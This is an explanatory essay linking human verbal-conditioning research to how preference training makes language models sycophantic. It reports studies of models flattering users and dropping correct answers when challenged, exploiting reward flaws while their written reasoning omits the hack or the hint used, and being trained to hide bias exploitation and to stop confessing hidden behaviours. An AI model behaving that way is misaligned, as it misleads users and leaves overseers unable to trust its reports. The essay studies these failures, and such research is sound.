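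De Houwer later helped produce some of the evidence against his own view. Anthony Greenwald had been running experiments in which a meaningless string of letters, such as DHJF, appeared briefly before a familiar word or name. One string always came before pleasant words, for example, and another before unpleasant ones. People had to classify the words about 150 milliseconds faster than normal, so they made many mistakes. After roughly 200 to 340 trials, each string appeared at random before either kind of word. If people had learned the connection, they should now classify a word more accurately when it followed the string that had previously come before words of its kind.

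De Houwer agreed to be an author only if the effect also appeared in his own laboratory in Ghent, and in 2013 it did. Across 14 experiments with strings that most people couldn't see, people learned the connection when the string filled at least 58 of the 75 milliseconds before the word. In six more experiments, with easily visible strings and an interval of 375 milliseconds, people who didn't become aware of the connection did not learn it.

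It is odd that people should learn unconsciously from strings they can't see but not from visible ones. Greenwald and De Houwer concluded that conditioning takes two forms, one of which works only over very short intervals. If they are right, the short-interval form would not help explain verbal conditioning, in which approval comes much later than 75 milliseconds after a person begins to say a word.

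One of their methods is also open to the objection that Shanks made to other studies. Some people could see the strings a little, so Greenwald and De Houwer estimated statistically how much someone would learn without seeing them at all. Random error in the visibility test can push this kind of estimate above zero even if all the learning depends on seeing. Running many experiments doesn't remove the problem, because each could have the same bias.

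Núñez and de Vicente found unconscious learning over longer intervals, using hidden words and electric shocks. They measured changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which people can't easily control. Half of the people who couldn't detect the words learned to react to the one that came before a shock, compared with 58 per cent of those who could read them. But among people who could tell that a word was there but couldn't read it, only 11 per cent learned. If seeing more of a word helps people learn, this group's figure should have fallen between the other two. Núñez and de Vicente had noted before their experiments that conscious effort can interfere with unconscious learning, which might explain the low figure, but the pattern is strange enough that the experiments need to be repeated.

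### What psychologists now disagree about

Psychologists' opinions still depend a good deal on which experiments they have in mind. A post from ABAI argues that Hefferline's work demonstrated learning without awareness beyond reasonable doubt, and that cognitive psychologists ignored it because it looked too much like behaviourism. By September 2025, other publications had cited the 1959 paper only 97 times. The post overstates the results when it says that all four groups performed similarly, since two of the three people who knew about the twitch but had no meter failed to increase it. The study was also missing a control group, and its neglect by critics doesn't make up for that.

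Skora, Scott and Jocham, by contrast, wrote in the introduction to their 2024 paper that recent evidence suggests instrumental conditioning requires awareness of the stimulus. That claim and ABAI's can both be true. Hefferline's participants heard the hum stop and start but didn't notice their own thumb movements, whereas Skora's participants didn't see the symbol meant to cue their response. A theory could require people to perceive events around them without requiring them to notice everything they do in response, or to be able to state how those events and responses are connected.

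Brewer's thesis was stronger than this, because it ruled out unconscious conditioning of any kind. The double-letter experiments are the most direct challenge to it from research on words, and among the easiest to repeat. In a larger study, researchers could record in advance how they would measure awareness, ask participants to choose from a list of possible rules as well as answer open questions, and balance the words for length, sound and familiarity. If participants still came to choose double letters but could not pick out the rule, it would be much harder to argue that they had consciously learned something else.

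## How does training on approval make a language model agree?

People in the double-letter experiments heard the approval but missed the rule behind it. In standard preference training, a person or program judges a language model's finished answers. The model doesn't receive this judgement, which only changes its weights, the numbers it uses to compute text. This can still make the model agree more often, and raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the model.

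### From a rater's choice to a change in the model

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, and then usually train it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. Suppose a user writes, "I think you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Isn't that amazing?" The model produces two answers, one that agrees and one that politely corrects the user, and a rater picks the one they prefer.

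After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores represents how likely a rater is to pick one answer over the other, usually by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that raters pick A is 50 per cent. If raters pick A with probability p, its score must be ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) higher than the other answer's. So if they prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, its score exceeds the correction's by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

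The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training doesn't push it towards whatever odd text happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known best compromise between the two:

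new probability = old probability × e^(score ÷ penalty), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the original model was as likely to agree with the user about the Great Wall as to correct them, and the penalty is 0.1. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by 0.1 gives 2.0, and e^2.0 is about 7.4. The odds of agreeing therefore rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88 per cent.

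| Original chance of agreeing | After training with a penalty of 1 | After training with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

With a penalty of 1, the model in the third row would agree exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. A smaller penalty gives the developers more of everything raters like, but it also enlarges a small bias toward agreement.

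The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, the Bradley-Terry formula fits those preferences, and training reaches the best compromise. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions and acknowledge that real training only approximates them. The example also assumes that there is only one way to agree and one way to correct.

Dropping that last assumption can make matters worse. A model might have ten equally common ways of agreeing. Suppose raters prefer each of nine to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so grovelling that they prefer it only 2 per cent of the time. The average score for agreeing would be slightly lower than the score for correcting. But training with a penalty of 0.1 would nearly eliminate the grovelling answer and favour the other nine, raising the chance of agreeing from 50 to 98 per cent.

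### How much do raters like agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this kind of bias in 15,000 choices that crowdworkers had made between pairs of answers. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that a crowdworker would pick an answer. Crowdworkers were also more likely to pick truthful answers, though no single feature changed the chance of an answer being picked by more than about 6 per cent.

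The models Sharma and colleagues tested are long out of date, and their analysis left open how often the agreeing answer was the better one. Users are often right, so a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with them may be right too. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took the answers in three collections of human choices and used a language model to grade how agreeable each one was and whether the user's claim was valid.

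| Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers choosing as if the request were their own (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users of a public site comparing models (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. The 55 per cent in the worked example is therefore realistic. But much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

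The three groups differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points among the crowdworkers. Among the Community Alignment annotators, it lost slightly more often than it won.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. This fits the high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the collections also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who is rating.

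*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers records which one the rater preferred but not why, and agreement is easily mistaken for quality. The Community Alignment results count against the strongest form of this argument, because those annotators also chose between answers and hardly favoured agreement.

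### Does training raise agreement?

A bias among raters matters only if the reward model learns it and the language model then learns it from the reward model. Shapira and colleagues tested both steps. They took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, and several publicly available reward models scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that endorsed the wrong answer scored higher on average.

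For the second step, they had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement when the reward model scored the mistake higher than the correction, and less when it scored the correction higher. A model that had gone through preference training was also more sycophantic overall than one trained only on example answers.

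Sharma and colleagues had found less consistent effects with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Keeping the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two kinds of sycophancy. But during training, Claude 2 increasingly praised arguments that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training probably also contributed.

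The reward model's scores also depended on how well an answer was written. When users stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with them higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still won 45 per cent of the time. The model's apparent preference for agreement may therefore be due in part to its scoring explanations highly.

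Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they changed only the reward between training runs. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another language model as the judge, with different grading instructions for each copy. For each of 20 values, one set of instructions favoured the value and another favoured its opposite. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

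After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges favoured the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, those whose judges favoured the opposites in 36.9 per cent, and a model with a neutral judge in 37.9 per cent. The difference between the first two groups was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and almost 3 at the end.

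The design resembles the one Endler and colleagues used to study conformity, but the effect is much less impressive. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and when 20 values were picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Most of the inappropriate agreement also appeared with the neutral judge.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

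OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

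An invented example shows how adding a signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal makes up 80 per cent of the total, the correction scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 higher overall. If the two signals count equally, the agreeing answer scores 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10 higher. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up agreeing 20 per cent of the time under the first mixture and 73 per cent under the second.

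OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. Its account is good evidence that user approval was part of the reward, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy that approval caused.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they also relied on approval. A small number of users tried the model before release, and OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which favor a model trained to earn approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because the users seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A click records what someone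 thinks on reading an answer, and people may only find out later that the model should have contradicted them.

Sycophancy seems harder to remove than many other faults. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

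Making a model less flattering doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the model in the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that OpenAI's announcement included no figures for the decrease in flattery.

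### Training compared with a murmur

Greenspoon said "mm-hmm" after a single word, but preference training usually rewards a whole answer. An agreeing answer may also be clear, kind and correct, and the score doesn't separate agreement from these other qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement in general with reward.

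Agreeing with the user overlaps with being right, just as naming jewels overlapped with saying plurals for the imaginary speaker Helen. Agreeing and being right differ only when the user is wrong. Helen had a correlated hypothesis, but a model's weights can shift toward agreement without any hypothesis.

Both procedures depend on the operant level, which is how often a behavior occurs before it is reinforced. A speaker who never says an adverb gives the experimenter nothing to approve of. In the formula for preference training, an answer's new probability is a multiple of its old one, so the probability of an answer the model never produces stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues likewise conclude that training has almost no effect on agreement if the original model confidently gives the correct answer whatever the user believes.

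Training can produce agreement even if nobody wants it to. Greenspoon set out to reinforce plural nouns, while raters are usually trying to pick the more helpful answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that it still gives to crowdworkers. The ratings are used to train a reward model, whose scores are used to train the language model, which ends up agreeing with users who may never have rated anything. In Insko and Cialdini's two-factor account, one factor is the volunteer's liking for the interviewer. That factor has no obvious counterpart here, because the language model receives only a numerical score, which doesn't convey how friendly or cold the rater was.

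Conditioning in people only sometimes carried over to new settings. A language model uses the same weights with everyone, so a change to them can spread much further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained their models on prompts from two of the collections of human choices, and the differences showed up on new questions written for imaginary users. In GPT‑4o, the change affected advice and emotional support as well as praise. But a change doesn't always spread evenly. Only some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training.

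When the Harvard experimenters stopped approving of a class of words, most speakers soon used those words less. A language model shows no such extinction after training ends, because its weights no longer change. If it agrees about the Great Wall 88 per cent of the time on the last day of training, it will still agree at that rate a year later.

The nearest equivalent to extinction would be to keep training with the penalty but without the reward. If every answer scores zero, e^(0 ÷ penalty) is 1, and the formula gives the original model's probabilities. A speaker can stop saying plural nouns because the listener has gone quiet, but a model needs more training or new instructions to change.

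The main difference is that a person has to hear the "mm-hmm" for it to work, whether it strengthens the response automatically or gives him a clue. In standard preference training, the score is not part of the text the model processes, and the next prompt includes no record of how the last answer scored. The model therefore can't use the score as a clue the way Dulany's speakers used "good".

The participants in Hefferline's experiment didn't notice their thumbs twitching, but they did hear the hum stop, which was their reward. The former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small to feel are a better parallel to a language model, because they didn't notice the reward.

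A model may write about its reward even though it never receives the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. If a model's reasoning includes a correct guess about what graders like, and the resulting answer scores well, training can make both the guess and the answer more probable. The guess could play the same role as the rule did for Dulany's speakers, even though the model is never told whether it was right.

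### Approval inside a conversation

Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so praise such as "great answer", or criticism, can affect the model's next reply without changing any weights. OpenAI also changed the text given to the model to limit the damage from the GPT‑4o update. On the Sunday night, before restoring the old version, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation.

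Sharma and colleagues asked five models questions, responded to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer. The models often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

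The user's doubt in these tests expresses disapproval, but it is also information, as "right" was in the experiments Postman discussed. A person who hears "Are you sure?" has some reason to check. The two would be easier to tell apart if the user expressed displeasure without questioning the facts, for example by writing "I was hoping for a different answer." A model that then changed a correct answer would have no new evidence to justify the change.

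In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured agreement on slightly more questions when the user had challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Training on such scores can make a model more likely to give way when a user objects.

Models also agree with users who have expressed neither approval nor disapproval. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a 2025 study in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families. These users stated their opinions directly, whereas Ostrom and Goldstein's respondents had to infer the interviewer's opinion from when he said "good".

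A description of the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions, each designed to get the model to agree with a particular imaginary person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

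Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 per cent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The models appear to have agreed in anticipation of disapproval, but the closed and open users also sent different messages, which may explain some of the difference.

Greenspoon reinforced one kind of remark and ignored the rest, which none of these experiments did. To test a model this way, a researcher could ask it for a long list of words and reply "mm-hmm" only after plural nouns. In a second conversation, the researcher would give the same number of replies, but after randomly chosen words. If plural nouns became more common only in the first conversation, the cause would be the link between the replies and plural nouns. The researcher could then stop replying and see whether plural nouns became less common.

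Approval inside a conversation resembles Greenspoon's procedure more closely than preference training does, because the speaker receives it between one utterance and the next. It is also open to his critics' objection, since the model's later words may depend on a pattern it has picked up from the earlier ones. Preference training is closer to the effect Greenspoon thought he had found, in which approval makes a response more frequent without the speaker being able to report the approval. His volunteers could at least have heard the murmur, whereas the approval used in preference training is not part of the model's input.

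## Can a language model report what it was rewarded for?

Greenspoon asked his volunteers afterwards what had happened, and researchers can ask a language model similar questions after training. A correct answer would show that the model has usable information about its own behaviour. It wouldn't show that the model is conscious, since a printer that correctly reports low ink has usable information about itself too.

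A language model has no memory of receiving approval, but training changed the weights that produce all its answers, including its answers about itself. It might therefore report that it often agrees with users, or even that agreeing earned high scores. The second would be a report of the contingency between agreement and reward, but most experiments have tested only the first.

### Describing a behaviour from examples

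In 2025 Betley and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, the best-known evidence that models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples that showed a behaviour but never described it, and the models could describe it afterwards. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of these tests on openly available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

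| Behaviour in the examples | A typical question | Answers that fitted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risky bets | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| The same, with "spring" | The same | 56% |

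These models had learned the behaviour through a very small change to their weights. When Bozoukov and colleagues changed more of the weights, the figures were 100, 82, 72 and 68 per cent.

Many of the questions include the right answer as an option. A model that picked at random would say "risk" half the time, and one that had always claimed to like risk would score 100 per cent without learning anything. Bozoukov and colleagues did not report how the models answered before training, but they ran a partial check using steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that change a model's output when added to its internal activity. A vector taken from risk training led to the "insecure code" answers only 18 to 22 per cent of the time, and one taken from code training led to the "risk" answers 10 or 11 per cent of the time. So the questions alone don't usually produce the right answer.

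Adding one vector reproduced nearly all the correct descriptions, so training may simply have made the model favour risk whenever the subject comes up. Answering "risk" would then be another risky choice rather than a report on earlier ones. Verplanck similarly argued that, in people, approval can strengthen a stated rule separately from the behaviour it describes. One test would be to ask the model what a cautious aunt would prefer. If it answers that she prefers risk too, its answer about itself is little evidence that it can report on its own choices.

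Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared models before and after training. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations too. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, self-ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

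The trivia models are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil. For the original model, the wrong answer would be "evil". This objection applies less to the code models, but they rated themselves only 0.36 after the harmful training.

The self-ratings also recovered more than the behaviour did. In the trivia models, harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the repair, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, so anyone relying on the ratings would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

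### Asking ordinary models about sycophancy

A model's description of itself can be correct because it fits language models in general. Their training text contains a lot of writing about chatbots, including complaints that they flatter people. A model that says "I may sometimes agree too readily" could be repeating those complaints.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this in nine areas, including sycophancy. They used twelve models, counting three twice because those models ran both with and without written reasoning. In the sycophancy test, each model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many school and university subjects. The user then insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers counted how often the model gave up a correct answer. They also asked each model to predict how often it would do so in each subject.

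The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and the models' behavior. A correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation for sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.03 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.19 |
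| Its answer about itself, given the exact questions | 0.37 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.43 |
| How often other models gave way | 0.67 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and observing other models predicted it much better than either. When they were not shown the exact questions, most models denied almost uniformly that they would give way. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted 0 per cent for every subject. Some models rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave way most.

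The test is demanding, though, because a model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero, even if that rate was about right on average. A person may know that he gives in too easily without knowing whether he does so more often about law or chemistry. But the models' predictions about themselves were also too low overall, by an average of 19 percentage points across the nine areas. In the areas where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general.

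If the models had the information but had learned not to admit faults, a more private way of answering might have revealed it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method from surveys in which a model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many apply to it. They compared its totals for lists with and without the embarrassing item, so the model never had to admit to that item directly. This worked no better, which suggests that the models more likely lacked the information than hid it, although Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments can't fully separate the two explanations.

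The models showed one small sign of self-knowledge. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions about their own sycophancy added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted. Blandfort and Pawar had not planned this comparison, and a model could also produce the result by reading the questions well.

### Training a model to describe itself

Models may get better at reporting on themselves with practice. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data to predict it. Since the training data was the same, this is evidence that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

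Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar with a habit close to sycophancy, the tendency to say yes regardless of the content. They measured it by how much more readily a model endorses a statement about itself when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They trained four models on records of their own answers, and each became far better at predicting this difference on new topics. But the training also changed the tendency the models were learning to predict. Llama's tendency changed most, and its predictions partly described its behavior before the training.

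*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result.

 

Researchers trained models to explain how hints affected their answers, using explanations that matched the original model's behaviour. The trained models' explanations still matched their own current behaviour better than they matched the original model's. This was also true of all four other models the researchers tried.

The two results may differ because the models had to describe different things. A hint affects a single answer while the model is producing it. Questions about sycophancy are usually about a rate, such as how often a model gives way to users, which exists only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a model can learn to report effects on a single answer from its own processing, but can only memorise rates.

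### Hints that explanations leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a little like the notes DeNike's speakers wrote during the session. Researchers can check whether this reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer.

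As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that text suggesting a particular answer shifted models' answers considerably, but the models' explanations never mentioned that text. When the suggestion is the user's own opinion, this shift is sycophancy, and the explanation omits the user's influence.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to measure the omission in newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed a hint they had used well under 20 per cent of the time. Training that rewarded correct final answers improved disclosure at first, but soon stopped helping. The models also left out reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the task properly, although nobody had trained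 them to hide it.

Some of the switches happen by chance, but this can't explain such low disclosure rates. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions in 100 and mentions the hint in 6 of those 40 answers. If 5 of the 40 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint influenced 35 answers, and the disclosure rate rises only from 15 to about 17 per cent.

Two surveys suggest that newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made models rely more on hints without a matching rise in disclosure. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that reason at length disclose more than other models. These reasoning models often reveal a reward hack that takes several steps to work out, but tend not to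 mention a simple one. This would make sense if they mainly write down what they need to solve the problem.

A model that leaves out a hint may still be able to report it. Nobody has asked the model about influences, and a person explaining why he chose option C might also talk about the chemistry without mentioning the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to check option C first and find a good argument for it, and the written argument would then be part of how it reached the answer. This defence is weaker for the reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

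In the hint experiments, researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, a control that most verbal conditioning experiments lacked. If a model's explanation omits a hint that was in its prompt, there is little reason to expect the model to give a good account of reward scores it never received.

### Detecting an injected concept

In another group of experiments, researchers ask a model about its internal activity while it is answering. They find the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as bread, add it to the model's processing, and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. The text never mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer by reading.

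*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such tests that Claude models have a "limited, functional form" of introspective awareness. The two best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported one that wasn't there, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always claimed to notice something would also appear to detect every injection.

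*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on other models and found that the models could tell something was unusual but often made up what it was. A model might similarly detect that training had changed it, then guess at a familiar explanation for the change.

The wording around a question can greatly affect what a model reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied any injection, although its internal activity showed signs that it had detected one. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Unusually, this encouragement increased correct reports without producing many false ones. A short interview would have missed nearly all of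 this, just as Levin's general questions missed most of his aware speakers.

These experiments test whether a model can detect something happening inside it at the time of the question. A reward that ended months earlier leaves only changed weights, so a model that can detect the concept of bread may still be unable to describe its training.

### Models trained to flatter

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closest to interviewing a sycophantic model in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, so that other researchers could practise finding them. The behaviours included flattering users and deferring to users who were wrong. Some copies learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

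Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to stop confessing. A model that has read documents about its own deference is like the students whom Richman and colleagues told about the pronouns. Its confession shows that it can repeat a description and apply it to itself. Models that learned from conversations are a closer match for preference training. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that these models rarely described their behaviour even before they were trained to hide it.

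This seems to conflict with Betley and colleagues' findings, but the questions differed. Asking a model whether it prefers risk or safety tests recognition, while asking what makes it unusual tests recall. Models, like people, may recognise things they can't recall. The behaviours also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether this explains the apparent conflict.

Watching the models worked better than asking them. After the training against confession, another AI system could still reliably identify flattery by chatting with the model, because the flattery appeared in ordinary replies. Deference was harder to spot. The system found it in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting alone, and in 41 of 64 when it also had summaries of longer test conversations.

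An interview is useful only if the model has the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 smaller models from the same collection. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed, so if the other six had denied the behaviour in an interview, their denials might have been accurate.

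Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closest to asking a model about its reward. They questioned a model that three of them had helped train in 2025 to exploit a reward model's biases and hide that it was doing so. In its answers to 100 general questions, the model reported two of 52 bias-exploiting behaviours. They then attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained on hundreds of other models to bring out such reports. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the behaviours, but it never reported that it was trying to please a reward model.

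A strict interviewer would class this model as unaware, because it didn't name the rule that linked the behaviours. It did name habits that would each earn a higher score, much as Helen could name jewels and furniture without mentioning plurals. But the model's training included documents about its behaviour, so it didn't have to work everything out from reward. The adapter also often produced false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a model without these behaviours, it tended to report behaviours from the adapter's own training.

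### Designing an interview for a sycophantic model

A sycophantic model is especially hard to interview because it tends to agree with the interviewer. If a researcher asks, "You tend to flatter people, don't you?", a yes may only be more flattery. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user promises not to report the model and asks whether, "just between us", it really experiences things. The sycophantic reply is to confide that there is "something there", when it would be better for the model to say that it can't tell.

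*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that four models fine-tuned on sycophantic answers became more likely to recognise a test, though the change in one of them could be due to chance. Its researchers suggest that some apparent misbehaviour in tests comes from models giving researchers what they seem to want. Page's students did much the same when they marked the syllables as he expected.

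There seems to be no published study in which researchers make a model sycophantic through preference training alone and then ask it about its sycophancy. To run one, researchers could train three copies of the same model on the same prompts, using a judge's scores. The judge would score the first copy's answers higher for agreeing with the user and the second copy's higher for disagreeing, while the third copy's scores would not depend on agreement. No prompt or training example would mention sycophancy. The researchers would then measure how often each copy agreed with users who were wrong, and ask each copy to estimate its own rate.

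The numbers in this table are invented.

| Copy rewarded for | Agrees with mistaken users | Estimates if it knows only about chatbots in general | Estimates if it knows about itself but understates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Disagreeing | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Something unrelated | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The estimates in the last column are all too low, but they rise and fall with the behaviour, so they contain information about it. The estimates in the third column do not, even though 10 per cent is closer to the truth for the second copy than 30 per cent is for the first. Asking for a number also helps because there is no obvious answer to agree with. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers could ask both whether the model goes along with mistaken users and whether it corrects them, and treat a yes to both as agreement with the question rather than a report of behaviour.

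The copies should also estimate the agreement rate for AI systems in general and for each other. If the first copy gives an estimate of 30 per cent for every chatbot, training has changed what it writes about agreement, not its ability to report on its own behaviour. The interviewer should start with open questions and then offer a list of possible habits, including related ones such as being polite or encouraging. A copy that picks "encouraging" should get partial credit, because it may have found a rule that overlaps with the right one.

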